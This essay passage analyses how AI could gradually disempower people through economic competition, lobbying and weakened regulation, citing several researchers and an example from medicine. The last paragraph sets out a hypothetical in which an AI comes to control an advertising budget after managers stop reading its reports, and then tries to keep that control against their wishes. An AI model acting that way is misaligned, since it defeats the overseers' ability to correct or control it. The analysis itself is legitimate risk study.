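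If AI could do most work better and more cheaply than people, a firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that didn't, so managers would have a reason to delegate more to AI every year. As wages fell, people would have less influence as consumers. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less need to keep its citizens happy. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and the media, which would make it harder for voters to protect their jobs by law. People could keep the right to vote, strike and boycott, but all three would achieve less.

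People might not notice that they were losing influence, because they could be getting richer. If their total income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, their share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it had been. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

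For this to happen, AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough to replace people in most of what they do, not to outwit them. If AI writes all the code, programmers can no longer get what they want by threatening to stop, even though, as Patel observes, skill at coding brings little power.

People can lose influence in this way without any AI gaining the power to use it as it chooses. Thousands of AI systems might each set prices, approve loans or order parts within narrow instructions, with none of them able to decide where the economy was going. As Bales argues, an AI could also gain power without people losing theirs, so the case for human disempowerment has to include a reason to think people would lose power. Bales finds several ways this could happen, but concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful.

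*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption and competition will defeat attempts to keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about keeping people in charge, because AI has its effects when people deploy it, and deployment gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to intervene. Medicine is one of their examples. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors reported using AI, but in 2024 only about 12% used it for help with diagnosis. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot.

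Those figures are too old to show how far doctors rely on AI now, but the example does show how a rule could stop the process. If every hospital must have a doctor answer for each diagnosis, no hospital can undercut the others by doing without one. Software companies and advertising agencies usually have no such rule, and a country that keeps its rules may still have to compete with one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect economic pressure on the rules themselves, since the firms that would gain from automation can lobby to relax them.

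A gradual handover could also make it easier for an AI to seize power later. Bales notes that people who take this possibility seriously expect AI systems to start with a great deal of power that humans have given them. If the managers of the advertising company stop reading the AI's reports because sales are good, the AI will control the budget without having tried to. If it then tried to keep that control against their wishes, it would be in a much stronger position than a cleverer AI that still needed a signature for every payment.
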